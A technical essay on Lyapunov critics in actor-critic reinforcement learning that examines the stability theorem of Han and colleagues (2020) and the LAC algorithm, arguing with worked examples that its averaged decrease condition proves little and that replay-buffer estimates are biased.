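# Lyapunov critics in actor-critic learning: what their stability guarantees rest on

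## What a Lyapunov function proves and what an actor-critic method learns

Reinforcement learning finds a controller by trial and error. A program acts on a system, records the cost of each action, and adjusts the controller to reduce later costs. Actor-critic methods do this with two neural networks, an actor that chooses the actions and a critic that estimates future cost. A Lyapunov critic is a network meant to serve as a Lyapunov function, which control theorists have used since Aleksandr Lyapunov's work of 1892 to prove that a system settles at its target. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained such a critic together with the actor in *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Control with Stability Guarantee*, and later work has extended their method.

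Combining reinforcement learning with a Lyapunov function is appealing because reinforcement learning needs no equations for the system, and a Lyapunov function would provide the assurance of stability that trial and error lacks. Whether a trained critic provides that assurance depends on which of its properties have been established, and at which states.

### The closed loop and its target

The state s is the list of numbers that describes the system at one instant. For a pole balancing on a cart, these are the position and speed of the cart and the angle and angular speed of the pole. A policy π assigns each state an action a or a probability distribution over actions. A transition is one step from s to the next state s′, and each transition has a cost c(s, a). In the stabilisation tasks of Han and colleagues, the cost is the expected distance of the next state from the target.

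A fixed policy and the system it controls form a closed loop. If the loop is deterministic, its next state is s′ = f(s), where s is the current state. An equilibrium is a state where f(s) = s, so the loop stays there unless something disturbs it. The equilibrium of interest is the target, which textbooks place at zero for convenience.

*Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* (Bof, Carli and Schenato, 2018) collects the standard definitions. An equilibrium is stable if trajectories stay as close to it as one likes, provided they start close enough. It is asymptotically stable if, in addition, trajectories from some neighbourhood converge to it. That neighbourhood may be tiny, so a practical claim also needs the region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the closed loop converges to the equilibrium.

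### Why pointwise decrease gives convergence

Let D be a region around the equilibrium, and let f and L be continuous. L is a Lyapunov function on D, in the strict sense that gives convergence, if

- L(0) = 0,
- L(s) > 0 at every other state of D,
- L(f(s)) − L(s) < 0 at every state of D except the equilibrium.

The last line is the decrease condition. Because it applies to each state separately, it is a condition of pointwise decrease.

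The proof of convergence starts with a number β and the sublevel set Ω, which contains all states in D where L is at most β. We assume that Ω is closed and bounded and that no step from Ω leads out of D. A trajectory that starts in Ω stays there, because L starts at or below β and each step lowers it. The values L(s₀), L(s₁), L(s₂), … decrease but cannot go below zero, so they approach some limit ℓ ≥ 0.

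Suppose ℓ were positive. The trajectory would then stay in the set of states with L between ℓ and β, which is closed and bounded and excludes the equilibrium. On this set the drop L(s) − L(f(s)) is continuous and positive, so it has a smallest value m > 0. Each step would lower L by at least m, so after more than (β − ℓ)/m steps L would be below ℓ, a contradiction. Hence ℓ = 0, and since L vanishes only at the equilibrium, the state converges to it. All of Ω is therefore in the region of attraction.

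A single state can break this argument. If the closed loop has a second equilibrium inside Ω, a trajectory that starts there stays there, so the drop at that state is zero and no positive m exists.

The proviso about leaving D matters because time is discrete. A continuous-time trajectory must cross the boundary of a region to leave it, but a discrete-time trajectory can jump over the boundary to a state where nobody has checked L. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) therefore requires that, from every state in the certified set, L decreases and the next state lies inside the box being checked. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (Wu, Kantaros and colleagues, 2023) includes the second requirement in its definition of an invariant sublevel set.

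The closed loop s′ = 0.5s on the number line has the Lyapunov function L(s) = s². Since L(s′) = 0.25s², each step changes L by −0.75s², which is negative everywhere except at zero. From s = 8, the state moves through 4, 2 and 1 while L falls from 64 to 16, 4 and 1. The same calculation holds for every state, so the region of attraction is the whole line.

For the loop s′ = s³, the same L changes by s⁶ − s² at each step, which is negative only for nonzero states strictly between −1 and 1. A trajectory that starts at 0.9 converges to zero, one that starts at exactly 1 stays there, and one that starts at 1.1 goes to 1.33, 2.36 and 13.1 and keeps growing. The target is still asymptotically stable, but its region of attraction ends at −1 and 1.

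Conversely, Bof and colleagues prove that if the state approaches the equilibrium exponentially fast, a Lyapunov function exists near the equilibrium. They build one by summing the squared distances from the equilibrium over sufficiently many future steps. A sum of future costs is therefore a natural candidate for a Lyapunov function, and a critic estimates such a sum.

### What noise does to the guarantee

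When transitions are random, L can rise on some steps even in a well-behaved closed loop. The usual substitute is to require that L decrease in expectation at each state, E[L(s′) | s] < L(s), where the expectation is over the random outcomes of one step from s.

How much this proves depends on whether the noise vanishes at the target. Suppose first that the noise scales with the state, as in s′ = (0.5 + w)s, where w is random with mean zero and variance σ². Then E[L(s′) | s] = (0.25 + σ²)s². If σ² is below 0.75, the expected value of L shrinks by a fixed factor from every state, and the expected squared distance from the target tends to zero, which is called mean-square stability. *Detectability, Observability and Lyapunov-Type Theorems of Linear Discrete Time-Varying Stochastic Systems* (2015) gives Lyapunov conditions for the exponential form of this stability in linear systems with such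 multiplicative noise. Han and colleagues use a similar property, stability in mean cost, in which the expected cost tends to zero.

Now suppose the noise stays at full strength, so that s′ = 0.5s + w. The expected change in L is −0.75s² + σ², which is negative only where s² exceeds 4σ²/3. Closer to the target, L rises on average. No other choice of L would prevent this at the target, because L is zero there and positive wherever the noise pushes the state. The expected squared distance converges to 4σ²/3 instead of zero, so the loop is not mean-square stable.

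Culbertson, Cosner and colleagues (2023), in *Input-to-State Stability in Probability*, treat the general case. Their condition amounts to

E[L(s′) | s] ≤ (1 − α)L(s) + φ,

with α between zero and one and φ a constant that grows with the noise. It ensures expected decrease only where L exceeds φ/α. In the example α is 0.75 and φ is σ², which gives the same threshold of 4σ²/3. From the inequality they derive that the state keeps returning to any sublevel set above the threshold, and that over a finite horizon it stays within some bound with a probability as near to one as desired. An unlimited horizon is out of reach under Gaussian noise. Each step carries some fixed chance of a kick large enough to throw the state out of a given bounded set, so the probability of staying inside for ever is zero.

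If the disturbance has a hard limit, we can prove more. In the example, if |w| never exceeds 1, then |s′| is at most 0.5|s| + 1, so for any distance greater than 2, the state eventually comes within that distance of the target and stays there. Such a loop is called ultimately bounded. *Toward Reliable Designs of Data-Driven Reinforcement Learning Tracking Control for Euler-Lagrange Systems* (2021) adopts a definition that requires a bound b such that every trajectory starting within a distance a comes within b after some number of steps and stays there, where the number of steps does not depend on the starting time. Ultimate boundedness is weaker than convergence, and its usefulness depends on the size of b.

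Enlarging the target from a point to a set can recover convergence. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, assume a target set that the closed-loop system cannot leave once inside. They require L to fall in expectation by at least a fixed amount at every state outside the set, and prove that the state then reaches the set with probability one.

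### Actor, critic and replay buffer

Everything so far assumes that f is known. Model-free reinforcement learning starts instead from recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a cost and the next state.

For a given state and action, the critic estimates the total discounted cost that the current policy will incur from there. The cost k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is less than one, so the total is c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …. Discounting keeps this infinite sum finite, but it also gives little weight to the distant future. At γ = 0.99, a cost 500 steps ahead is weighted by less than a hundredth.

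The total cost from s equals the first cost, c, plus γ times the total from s′. Each critic update therefore moves the critic's output at (s, a) towards c plus γ times its output at s′ for an action the actor would choose there. Each actor update moves the actor towards actions for which the critic's estimate is low. The two updates alternate, and neither runs to completion before the other begins.

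The source of the training transitions matters for stability claims. Some algorithms collect new transitions for every update, which requires a lot of data collection. Others store past transitions in a replay buffer and draw training batches from it. They need far less new data, but many of the stored transitions come from earlier policies, which may have visited different states and chosen different actions than the current one.

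*Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) combined a replay buffer with a policy that chooses actions partly at random. The algorithm maximises reward, the negative of cost, plus a temperature α times the policy's entropy. Entropy is the mean of −log π(a|s), which is large when the policy spreads its choices over many actions and small when it nearly always picks the same one. The entropy term makes the program explore, and α sets how much reward it gives up to do so. Han and colleagues use the same framework but constrain the entropy to stay above a minimum.

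A policy that still varies its actions near the target adds persistent noise there. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, treat the final policy as deterministic, reasoning that only the mode of its distribution, the most likely action, is used at test time. This removes the noise, but the closed loop then differs from the one that produced the training data.

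Training an ordinary critic does not require its output to fall from one state to the next. Methods with a Lyapunov critic add this aim, typically through a term in the actor's update that penalises a higher value of L at s′ than at s. The resulting function fits the aim on the training batches as closely as the optimiser managed. In *Stabilizing Neural Control Using Self-Learned Almost Lyapunov Critics*, Chang and Gao (2021) do not expect to certify that the critic is a true Lyapunov function, because their program has no access to the dynamics and estimates the change in L from pairs of consecutive states. They use weaker conditions instead, which allow violations in small enough regions of the state space.

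### Four meanings of "the decrease condition holds"

Wu and colleagues list the method of Han and colleagues among those that do not guarantee stability, although Han and colleagues claim the guarantee in their paper's title. Such disagreements are hard to judge without knowing where L is supposed to decrease. There are four possibilities, which differ in what one has to know to establish them.

| Where L falls | Precise statement | What one has to know |
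|---|---|---|
| At the sampled transitions | L(s′) < L(s) for each stored pair of states | The stored pairs |
| On average over a distribution of states | The mean of L(s′) − L(s) is negative when s follows that distribution | Enough draws from that distribution, under the present policy, to estimate a mean |
| Along the trajectory now running | L is lower after each step than before it | The measured state; to enforce the decrease in advance, also a prediction of the next state |
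| At every state of a region | L(f(s)) < L(s) for each state of the region except the equilibrium | The function f, or a model of it with an error bound |

In the loop s′ = s³ with L = s², ten thousand transitions from states between −0.9 and 0.9 all pass the test, except any at zero, yet L rises at 1.1. Sampled enforcement, which penalises violations at collected transitions, therefore acts only where there are data. Extending a passing result to nearby states requires a bound on how quickly the change in L varies. If L drops by m at the sample, and the change in L varies by at most K per unit of distance, then L also falls at every state closer than m/K. Transitions in a replay buffer may also be out of date, because the stored s′ followed from an old action and the current policy may choose a different one.

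L can decrease on average even when it rises at some states in the data. Suppose that 90 per cent of the states in a distribution lie at 0.9 and 10 per cent at 1.1. L falls by 0.279 at 0.9 and rises by 0.562 at 1.1, for a mean change of −0.195. The averaged condition holds, but every trajectory from 1.1 diverges. Swapping the two weights changes the mean to +0.478, although the closed loop and L stay the same. Whether an averaged condition holds therefore depends on the distribution. The 2020 theorem of Han and colleagues uses the distribution that describes where the closed loop spends its time in the long run. Long and colleagues instead average over future steps. They let L rise on single steps as long as a weighted mean of its values over several future steps is below its present value. They require this from every state, so they still obtain asymptotic stability.

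A decrease in L along one trajectory is evidence only about that trajectory's starting state. Even from that start, the state may never approach the target, because L can fall at every step and still level off above zero. For example, the loop s′ = 0.5s + 0.5, started at 2, passes through 1.5 and 1.25 on its way to 1, so L = s² keeps falling but never drops below 1. Ruling this out requires a minimum drop at each step that does not shrink toward zero while the state remains away from the target. Noise adds another problem, because a run samples only one random outcome from each state it visits, while the stochastic condition concerns the mean over all outcomes.

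The convergence proof uses pointwise decrease over a region. For s′ = s³, this condition holds on every interval from −r to r with r below 1 and fails on every larger one. No one can test every state in an interval individually, and Han and colleagues give this as their reason for using an average. Researchers who keep the pointwise condition need stronger assumptions about the system. Wu and colleagues assume that f is known and Lipschitz continuous, which means that its output changes at a bounded rate as its input changes. Lechner and colleagues also need the probability distribution of the disturbance, because sampling it would give only a statistical bound on the expected decrease. Under such assumptions, a solver or a sufficiently fine grid can determine in a finite computation whether the condition holds at infinitely many states.

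## The stability theorem of Han and colleagues (2020)

The guarantee in the title of Han and colleagues' 2020 paper rests on a single theorem, which replaces pointwise decrease in L with an average decrease over the states that the closed loop visits in the long run. But over this long-run distribution, the mean of L at the next state equals its mean at the present state, whatever L is. The averaged decrease condition can therefore hold only if the long-run cost is already zero, which is what the theorem is supposed to prove.

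### Assumptions and statement

For a fixed policy, let c(s) be the expected cost at state s when that policy chooses the action. The starting state s₀ comes from a probability density ρ, and sₜ is the state after t steps. The closed loop is stable in mean cost if, for some b > 0, E[c(sₜ)] tends to zero from every starting state with c(s₀) ≤ b. If b can be arbitrarily large, the stability is global.

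Han and colleagues make three assumptions:

- The closed loop is ergodic with a unique stationary distribution q, and the distribution of sₜ converges to q as t grows. Roughly, the loop forgets where it started.
- The start density ρ is positive at every state with c(s) ≤ b, so that every state in the claimed region has a chance of being the start.
- The probability densities of s₀, s₁, s₂, … all stay below one common bound M. This assumption appears only in the proof, in a parenthesis.

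Under these assumptions, the closed loop is stable in mean cost if there are a function L ≥ 0 and positive constants α₁, α₂ and α₃ such that

α₁c(s) ≤ L(s) ≤ α₂c(s) at every state s, and

E[L(s′) − L(s)] ≤ −α₃E[c(s)] when s follows μ.

Here μ is the sampling distribution, the limit of the average of the distributions of s₀, s₁, …, sₙ as n goes to infinity. It gives the fraction of time the loop spends in each part of the state space over an infinite run.

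The bounds keep L between two constant multiples of the cost. They apply at every state, but they are easy to satisfy, since L = c meets them with α₁ = α₂ = 1. The stability proof therefore depends mainly on the averaged inequality.

The conclusion is also somewhat weaker than the usual notions of stability. Asymptotic stability requires a trajectory that starts near the target to stay near it while it converges, but stability in mean cost does not. Han and colleagues equate stability in mean cost with mean-square stability when the cost is the norm of the state, but mean-square stability concerns the squared norm. Suppose that at step n the state is at distance n from the target with probability 1/n² and at the target otherwise. Its mean distance is 1/n, which tends to zero, but its mean squared distance is 1 at every step.

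### One inequality in place of infinitely many

Earlier stability theorems for Markov chains, the random processes that these closed loops form, require infinitely many inequalities when the state is continuous. Han and colleagues present their theorem as a way to avoid this, because it requires only one inequality, about a mean. A mean can be estimated from recorded transitions without equations for the system. The number of samples needed for a given accuracy depends on how much the sampled quantity varies, and the estimate doesn't require a grid that grows with the dimension of the state.

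The theorem also does not require the policy to be optimal. An earlier analysis of deterministic systems proved stability for the optimal controller of a discounted cost, provided the discount factor was close enough to one. Training a neural network for a finite time does not guarantee an optimal policy, so a criterion that applies to any policy is more useful. Han and colleagues' learning algorithm uses the averaged inequality as a constraint on the actor and estimates it from a replay buffer.

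### How the proof runs

The proof of Han and colleagues has five steps.

1. Since the distribution of sₜ converges to q, the running average of these distributions converges to q as well. Hence μ = q.

2. The left side of the averaged inequality is an integral that contains a limit, because μ is itself a limit of averages. To move the limit outside the integral, the proof invokes the dominated convergence theorem. This theorem allows the exchange if a single function with a finite integral lies above every function in the sequence. The bound M on the densities, together with L ≤ α₂c, supplies the candidate Mα₂c.

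3. The sum then telescopes. The state that follows sₜ is sₜ₊₁, so the mean change in L at step t is E[L(sₜ₊₁)] − E[L(sₜ)]. When we add these changes over n steps, every intermediate term appears once with a plus and once with a minus, which leaves

   (1/n)(E[L(sₙ)] − E[L(s₀)]).

4. L is never negative, so this expression is at least −E[L(s₀)]/n, which tends to zero. The averaged inequality places it at or below −α₃ times the long-run mean cost. The long-run mean cost therefore cannot be positive, and since costs are never negative, it is zero.

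5. The result so far concerns a start drawn at random from ρ. To extend it to each start separately, the authors suppose that the expected cost from some s₀ in the region fails to tend to zero. Because ρ(s₀) > 0, they argue, the average over all starts would then stay positive too, which contradicts step 4.

### Why L drops out

Step 1 has a consequence that the proof does not draw. A stationary distribution is one that the closed loop preserves: if s follows q, then so does s′. The mean of L(s′) therefore equals the mean of L(s), as long as that mean is finite. With μ = q, the left side of the averaged inequality is zero, and the inequality becomes

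0 ≤ −α₃E[c(s)] when s follows q.

Since α₃ is positive and the cost is never negative, this holds exactly when the long-run mean cost is zero. That condition doesn't depend on L or the size of α₃, so if one function within the bounds satisfies the inequality, all of them do, including the cost itself.

An ordinary Lyapunov proof of convergence requires a function L that decreases at every state except the target, but the theorem's averaged inequality can also hold for an L that does not. Take a state with two components, x and y, and the closed loop x′ = 2y, y′ = 0. From (0, 1) the state moves to (2, 0) and then to the target at (0, 0), where it stays. The function x² + y² rises from 1 to 4 on the first step, so it is not a Lyapunov function. The function x² + 5y² is one, because its next value, 4y², is smaller than its current value at every state except the target. With x² + y² as the cost,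 both functions satisfy the theorem's bounds. Both also satisfy the averaged inequality, because in the long run the state is always at the target and every mean is zero.

Suppose that in a stabilisation task the closed loop stays at the target once it is there. Then the distribution that puts all its probability on the target is stationary. The theorem assumes that there is only one stationary distribution, so this one is q, and the averaged inequality holds automatically. If noise instead pushes the state off the target, the long-run mean cost is positive and the inequality fails for every L. Checking the inequality therefore shows only whether the target is an equilibrium. Convergence to the target comes from the assumption of ergodicity.

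That assumption excludes much of what a Lyapunov function normally has to rule out. For example, the loop s′ = s³ has equilibria at −1, 0 and 1, and remaining at any one of them is a stationary distribution. L cannot decrease at the two extra equilibria, so a pointwise decrease condition would rule this loop out. The theorem's assumptions exclude it without any check of L, but someone with only recorded transitions has no direct way to know that no other equilibrium exists.

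Averaging over states is not what empties the condition. Suppose the mean decrease held separately at each time step:

E[L(sₜ₊₁) − L(sₜ)] ≤ −α₃E[c(sₜ)] for every t.

Adding these inequalities gives α₃(E[c(s₀)] + E[c(s₁)] + …) ≤ E[L(s₀)]. The expected costs therefore have a finite sum, so they tend to zero for starts drawn from ρ. This argument needs neither a stationary distribution nor pointwise decrease, and a poor choice of L can violate the inequalities. The theorem also averages over time, and dividing by n removes the information in these sums. In a convergent loop, the total drop in L and the total cost are both finite, so their averages over an endless run are both zero.

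### A well-behaved loop that fails

With L = c = s², the loop s′ = 0.5s + w from the previous section, where w is independent noise with mean zero and variance 1, violates the averaged inequality for every positive α₃. The long-run mean of s² is 4/3, so the mean change in L is −0.75 × 4/3 + 1 = 0, as stationarity requires, but the inequality requires a mean change of at most −(4/3)α₃, which is negative.

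Yet the loop behaves well, since the effect of any initial state halves at each step and the state then fluctuates around the target with a standard deviation of about 1.15. Even a better controller, whose action could cancel the present state completely, would fail, because the loop would be s′ = w, with a long-run mean cost of 1. The distance-based cost of Han and colleagues gives the same result, since under persistent noise it is positive even at the target.

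The inequality can still appear to hold over a finite run. The figures below are for the same noisy loop started at 8, where L is 64. The last column gives the largest α₃ for which the mean change in L is at most −α₃ times the mean cost.

| Number of steps averaged | Mean change in L | Mean cost | Largest α₃ that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −6.27 | 9.69 | 0.65 |
| 100 | −0.627 | 2.17 | 0.29 |
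| 1,000 | −0.0627 | 1.42 | 0.044 |
| Limit of an endless run | 0 | 1.33 | None |

The negative values come from the initial approach to the target, which happens once and counts for less as the run gets longer. Without noise, the largest α₃ that satisfies the inequality would be 0.75 at every finite number of steps. So a finite-run version of the inequality distinguishes the two loops if α₃ stays fixed as the run gets longer. Taking the limit that defines μ removes this difference in rate and leaves only a comparison of long-run costs.

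This limits the practical use of the "one measurable inequality". If we could draw states from μ, the estimated mean change in L would be zero plus sampling error for every ergodic loop with a finite mean, however well it performs. We could also use those samples to estimate the long-run cost directly, without L. A clearly negative estimate of the mean change shows that the samples do not follow μ. They may come from the early part of each run, or from a replay buffer filled by other policies.

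### Bounded densities and convergence to a point

The common bound M on the densities conflicts with the conclusion. If the state converges to a single target, its probability concentrates in ever smaller neighbourhoods of that target, so the density there grows without limit. For s′ = 0.5s with starting states spread evenly between −1 and 1, the density is 0.5 at first and doubles at each step, reaching 512 after ten steps.

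A bound on the density also sets a lower limit on the long-run cost. Suppose the state is one number and its density never exceeds M. An interval of width 1/(2M) centred on the target then contains the state with probability at most one half. The state is therefore more than 1/(4M) from the target at least half the time, so its mean distance is at least 1/(8M). The same reasoning works in higher dimensions with a small ball in place of the interval. In a stabilisation task where only the target has zero cost, the bounded density thus keeps the long-run cost positive, but the averaged inequality requires it to be zero. Taken literally, the theorem's premises cannot all hold in such a task.

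The dominating function in step 2, Mα₂c, must also have a finite integral over the state space. The integral is infinite if the cost is the distance from the target and the state space is unbounded.

Both faults are in the proof technique and are simple to repair. Telescoping needs only the means of L at successive times, so the proof can avoid densities. If L is continuous and bounded, and the distribution of sₜ converges to q, then E[L(sₜ)] converges to the mean of L under q. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee*, restated the theorem with a cost clipped at a maximum value, which keeps L bounded. They again set μ equal to q, so the stationarity argument also applies to the restated theorem.

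A cost that is zero throughout a region, such as a tolerance band around the target, avoids the conflict with bounded densities, because the state can settle into that region while its density stays bounded. The averaged inequality then amounts to the claim that the loop eventually spends all its time in the region, and L still drops out.

### From the average start to each start

Step 5 of the proof treats a positive density at s₀ as if it gave s₀ a positive probability. Under a continuous distribution, any single state has probability zero, whatever its density. A bad starting state, or any set of them with total probability zero, therefore doesn't change the average over ρ.

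The loop s′ = s³ on the interval from −1 to 1 is a counterexample to this step. Let L = c = s², and let the starting states be uniformly distributed over the interval, with density 0.5 everywhere, including the end points. The expected cost after t steps is 1/(2 × 3ᵗ + 1), which is 1/3 at the start, 1/7 after one step and 1/19 after two, and tends to zero. Yet a loop started at exactly 1 stays there forever at a cost of 1, without producing the contradiction that the proof relies on.

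Whether this example satisfies the theorem's assumptions depends on what ergodicity means. The 2020 text requires the closed loop as a whole to be ergodic with a unique stationary distribution, which excludes a loop with equilibria at both −1 and 1. If ergodicity means that the loop approaches q from every start, step 5 is unnecessary, because every start leads to the same long-run behaviour. The 2026 restatement by Han and colleagues ties the stationary distribution to a given policy and initial distribution. If that means only that the limit from ρ exists and is unique, the example satisfies the assumptions and step 5 fails.

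The step can support convergence from almost every starting state, wherever the expected cost has a limit. Missing the exceptional states matters little for most engineering purposes, since disturbances would usually move the system off a state such as 1. The stationarity argument is a more serious objection because it applies to every starting state.

### Earlier and later versions of the condition

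*H∞ Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Robust Stability Guarantee* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), a paper on control under disturbances, had already used the averaged condition. The conclusions of its theorem are a bound on the accumulated cost in terms of the size of the disturbance and, when there is no disturbance, stability in mean cost. The condition there is a strict inequality, which with no disturbance requires the mean change in L to be less than −(α₃ + 1) times the mean cost. No closed loop can satisfy this, because the mean change is zero and the right side is at most zero. The 2020 theorem uses ≤ instead of <, so its condition can be satisfied, but only with equality.

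To justify exchanging the limit and the integral, the 2019 proof also assumes that the densities are less than one. Unlike a probability, a density can exceed one, as the example with a density of 512 shows. The 2020 proof uses the common bound M instead.

There seems to be no published rebuttal of the 2020 theorem. Wu and colleagues class the method among those without a guarantee, but other researchers have built on the averaged condition. Wang, Lan and colleagues, in *A Policy Optimization Method Towards Optimal-time Stability* (2023), criticise the earlier criteria because they promise convergence only in infinite time, and design a condition meant to speed it up. Their version requires

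E[L(s′) − L(s)] ≤ −kE[L(s) − λL(s′)],

where k and λ are positive and s follows what they explicitly call the stationary distribution. The means of L(s) and L(s′) are again equal, so this reduces to 0 ≤ −k(1 − λ)E[L(s)]. For λ below one, which is the range their algorithm uses, the mean of L has to be zero, and so does the mean cost. Their algorithm raises k and lowers λ during training to strengthen the constraint. Over the stationary distribution these changes have no effect, because every such pair of values imposes the same requirement.

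The constants can matter a great deal in training, however. Wang and colleagues ran the 2020 algorithm with its usual α₃ and with a larger one. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, the larger value reduced the accumulated cost from 119.5 to 1.8 in the scaled units they report. The theorem gives α₃ no such role, so the improvement is evidence about the training procedure, which averages over a replay buffer. Over the buffer's transitions, the mean of L at s′ can differ from its mean at s, and a larger α₃ pushes the actor harder towards states with low L. A constraint can therefore be a useful training signal even though the theorem behind it establishes nothing about the resulting policy.

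Under persistent noise, no controller can bring the expected cost to zero, so Han, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement learning control of constrained dynamic systems with uniformly ultimate boundedness stability*, aim for ultimate boundedness instead. They analyse it using only data, without a mathematical model. They apply this analysis to systems with safety constraints and propose two kinds of algorithm, one that learns from data collected under other policies and one that learns from the current policy's data. In simulated robotic tasks, they report that their method maintains safety better than existing reinforcement learning algorithms and withstands external disturbances.

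The noisy scalar loop is ultimately bounded when the noise is bounded, but not when the noise is Gaussian with unit variance. With Gaussian noise, the state is more than 2.5 away from the target about 3 per cent of the time, however long the loop runs.

This difference limits what any averaged condition could prove about ultimate boundedness. The mean change in L over the stationary distribution is still zero. A condition could instead average only over the steps up to N, the last time the state is outside the desired bound. If N is finite, the mean change in L over those steps need not be zero, so the argument from stationarity does not apply. Under Gaussian noise, however, there is no last time, because large disturbances keep recurring. The average then covers infinitely many steps, the sum telescopes, and the mean change is again zero, so a condition that requires it to be negative cannot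 hold.

Such a condition could therefore help with bounded noise but not with Gaussian noise. Even with bounded noise, a finite N implies that the state eventually stops leaving the bound, which is much of what ultimate boundedness means. A finite set of runs cannot establish this by itself, because the state may leave again after the last recorded step.

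## How the Lyapunov actor-critic algorithm is trained and tested

Han and colleagues apply their theorem through an algorithm called Lyapunov actor-critic (LAC). It estimates the averaged inequality from a replay buffer and adjusts the actor until the estimate satisfies the inequality. Most transitions in the buffer come from earlier policies, so meeting this condition is only weak evidence that the final policy satisfies the inequality. The experiments provide separate evidence, mainly about how well the trained controllers cope with disturbances.

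### What the critic learns

The Lyapunov critic L_c(s, a) depends on a state and an action. Its network outputs 16 numbers, f₁ to f₁₆, and the critic's value is the sum of their squares:

L_c(s, a) = f₁(s, a)² + f₂(s, a)² + … + f₁₆(s, a)².

This form rules out negative values. The theorem's L(s) is the mean of L_c(s, a) over the actions the policy may choose at s.

Training moves L_c towards a target by minimising the mean squared difference between them over the buffer. Han and colleagues use two targets. One is the discounted total cost, which they estimate as

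c + γ max L_c′(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the next action a′, and L_c′ is a copy of the critic that follows it slowly. The discount factor γ is 0.995. The maximum is odd in a formula for costs, because it selects the worst next action instead of one that the policy would choose.

The other target is the expected undiscounted sum of costs over a short horizon, c_t + c_{t+1} + … + c_{t+N}. It is more definite, but its variance grows with N. According to the LAC paper, the short sum should suit simple systems and the discounted total should suit complicated ones. Since LAC has no model to predict costs, the costs in the sum have to come from recorded runs, so they depend on whichever policy was acting at the time.

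### How the constraints steer the actor

The actor is a network f_θ(ε, s) that turns the state s and a random input ε into an action. LAC searches for parameters θ that satisfy two constraints:

- the buffer mean of L_c(s′, f_θ(ε, s′)) − L_c(s, a) + α₃c is at most zero,
- the buffer mean of −log π(a|s) is at least H.

The first constraint is the theorem's averaged inequality with all terms on one side. The second keeps the policy's entropy above a chosen minimum H. LAC has no separate objective of minimising cost.

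LAC multiplies each constraint's violation by a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, and adds the results to form the actor's loss. After each batch, the multiplier for the decrease constraint, λ, changes in proportion to the batch mean of the first expression, so it grows while the constraint fails and shrinks while it holds. λ stays between 0 and 1. The multiplier for the entropy constraint, β, works the same way but has no upper limit.

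Only L_c(s′, f_θ(ε, s′)) in the first constraint depends on θ. The other terms use stored actions and costs, so they do not affect the actor's gradient. Han and colleagues chose this because a gradient through −L_c(s, a) would push the actor to raise L at the present state. The actor therefore learns to choose actions with low L_c at the stored next states. An ordinary actor-critic method does nearly the same with its estimate of future cost. The size of the decrease and the constant α₃ affect the actor only through λ. If λ reaches zero, only the entropy term remains in the actor's update.

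In each training cycle, the algorithm runs an episode, adds the transitions to the buffer, and makes a series of updates to the critic, actor and multipliers. It repeats this cycle until the decrease constraint holds.

### Where the algorithm departs from the theorem

The theorem's average applies to the current closed loop, but the buffer's transitions can date back to the start of training. Staa (2024) reimplemented LAC in a Delft master's thesis, *Stability guarantees for learning based effort control in rigid robotics manipulators*, with a buffer of one million transitions. No training run was longer than that, so the buffer kept every transition, including those from the untrained actor.

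Han and colleagues claim that their estimator of the averaged inequality is unbiased even though it uses the stored action a. This would be correct if s followed the long-run distribution and a came from the current policy, because the mean of L_c(s, a) over actions would then equal L(s), and s′ would be a next state of the current closed loop. Neither condition holds for a replay buffer. Suppose that L_c(s, a) = s², that an old policy moved the state from 1 to 0.1, and that the current policy leaves it at 1. The stored transition contributes a drop of 0.99, but the drop under the current policy is zero.

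More data of the same kind do not remove this bias. As the buffer grows, the estimate approaches a mean over the policies that filled it, not the quantity in the theorem. In the journal version, Han and colleagues nevertheless describe the stability guarantee as asymptotic "in the number of data points". An unbiased estimate would not fix the method either, since the theorem's inequality holds only if the long-run cost is already zero.

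The critic is a sum of squares, which does not enforce the theorem's bounds α₁c ≤ L ≤ α₂c. It can be zero at a state with positive cost, which violates the lower bound, or positive at a state with zero cost, which violates the upper bound. Even a perfect fit to the training target may violate the upper bound. In the HalfCheetah task, a simulated two-legged robot has to run at 1 metre per second, and the cost is the squared error in speed. If the robot passes through that speed while accelerating, its current cost is zero but its future costs are positive, so no finite α₂ can satisfy the bound.

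Errors in the critic matter because the constraint depends on the difference between two of its outputs. With γ = 0.995, a constant cost c adds up to a discounted total of 200c. A one per cent error in that total is 2c, which is 20 times the required margin α₃c when α₃ is 0.1. Similar errors at s and s′ partly cancel, but the algorithm does not limit the error that remains.

The entropy constraint adds noise to the actions. For HalfCheetah, the minimum entropy is −6, or −1 for each of the six joint torques. If the torques were independent and Gaussian, each would have a standard deviation of about 0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1. The constraint applies to the average entropy over the replay buffer, so the policy could be less random near the target than elsewhere. But any noise that keeps moving the system off the target violates the theorem's inequality.

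The paper's only check on the condition after training is the final value of λ. It reports that λ ended at zero in every training run and concludes that the stability guarantee is valid. However, λ falls whenever the batch mean is negative, so it depends on the same buffer averages and shares their bias. Testing the final policy would require new transitions collected under that policy.

### A loop that passes and diverges

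Averaging can hide instability even when all the data come from the present policy and the critic has no error. Consider the closed loop

s′ = 0.5s if |s| is below 0.9, and s′ = 1.2s otherwise.

Let L = c = s² and α₃ = 0.1, and let the buffer contain one step from each of many states spread evenly from −1 to 1.

L falls by 0.75s² from states with |s| below 0.9 and rises by 0.44s² from the rest. The first group contributes 0.9³/3 = 0.243 to the mean of s² over the whole buffer, and so −0.75 × 0.243 = −0.182 to the mean change in L. The other states contribute 0.44 × (1 − 0.9³)/3 = 0.040. The total is −0.14, which satisfies the constraint that the mean change be at most −0.1 × 1/3 = −0.03.

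The constraint therefore holds by a comfortable margin, and λ would fall to zero. Yet the 10 per cent of trajectories that start with |s| of at least 0.9 diverge, with |s| growing by a fifth at every step. Over ten steps, the mean cost across all trajectories rises from 0.33 to 3.5.

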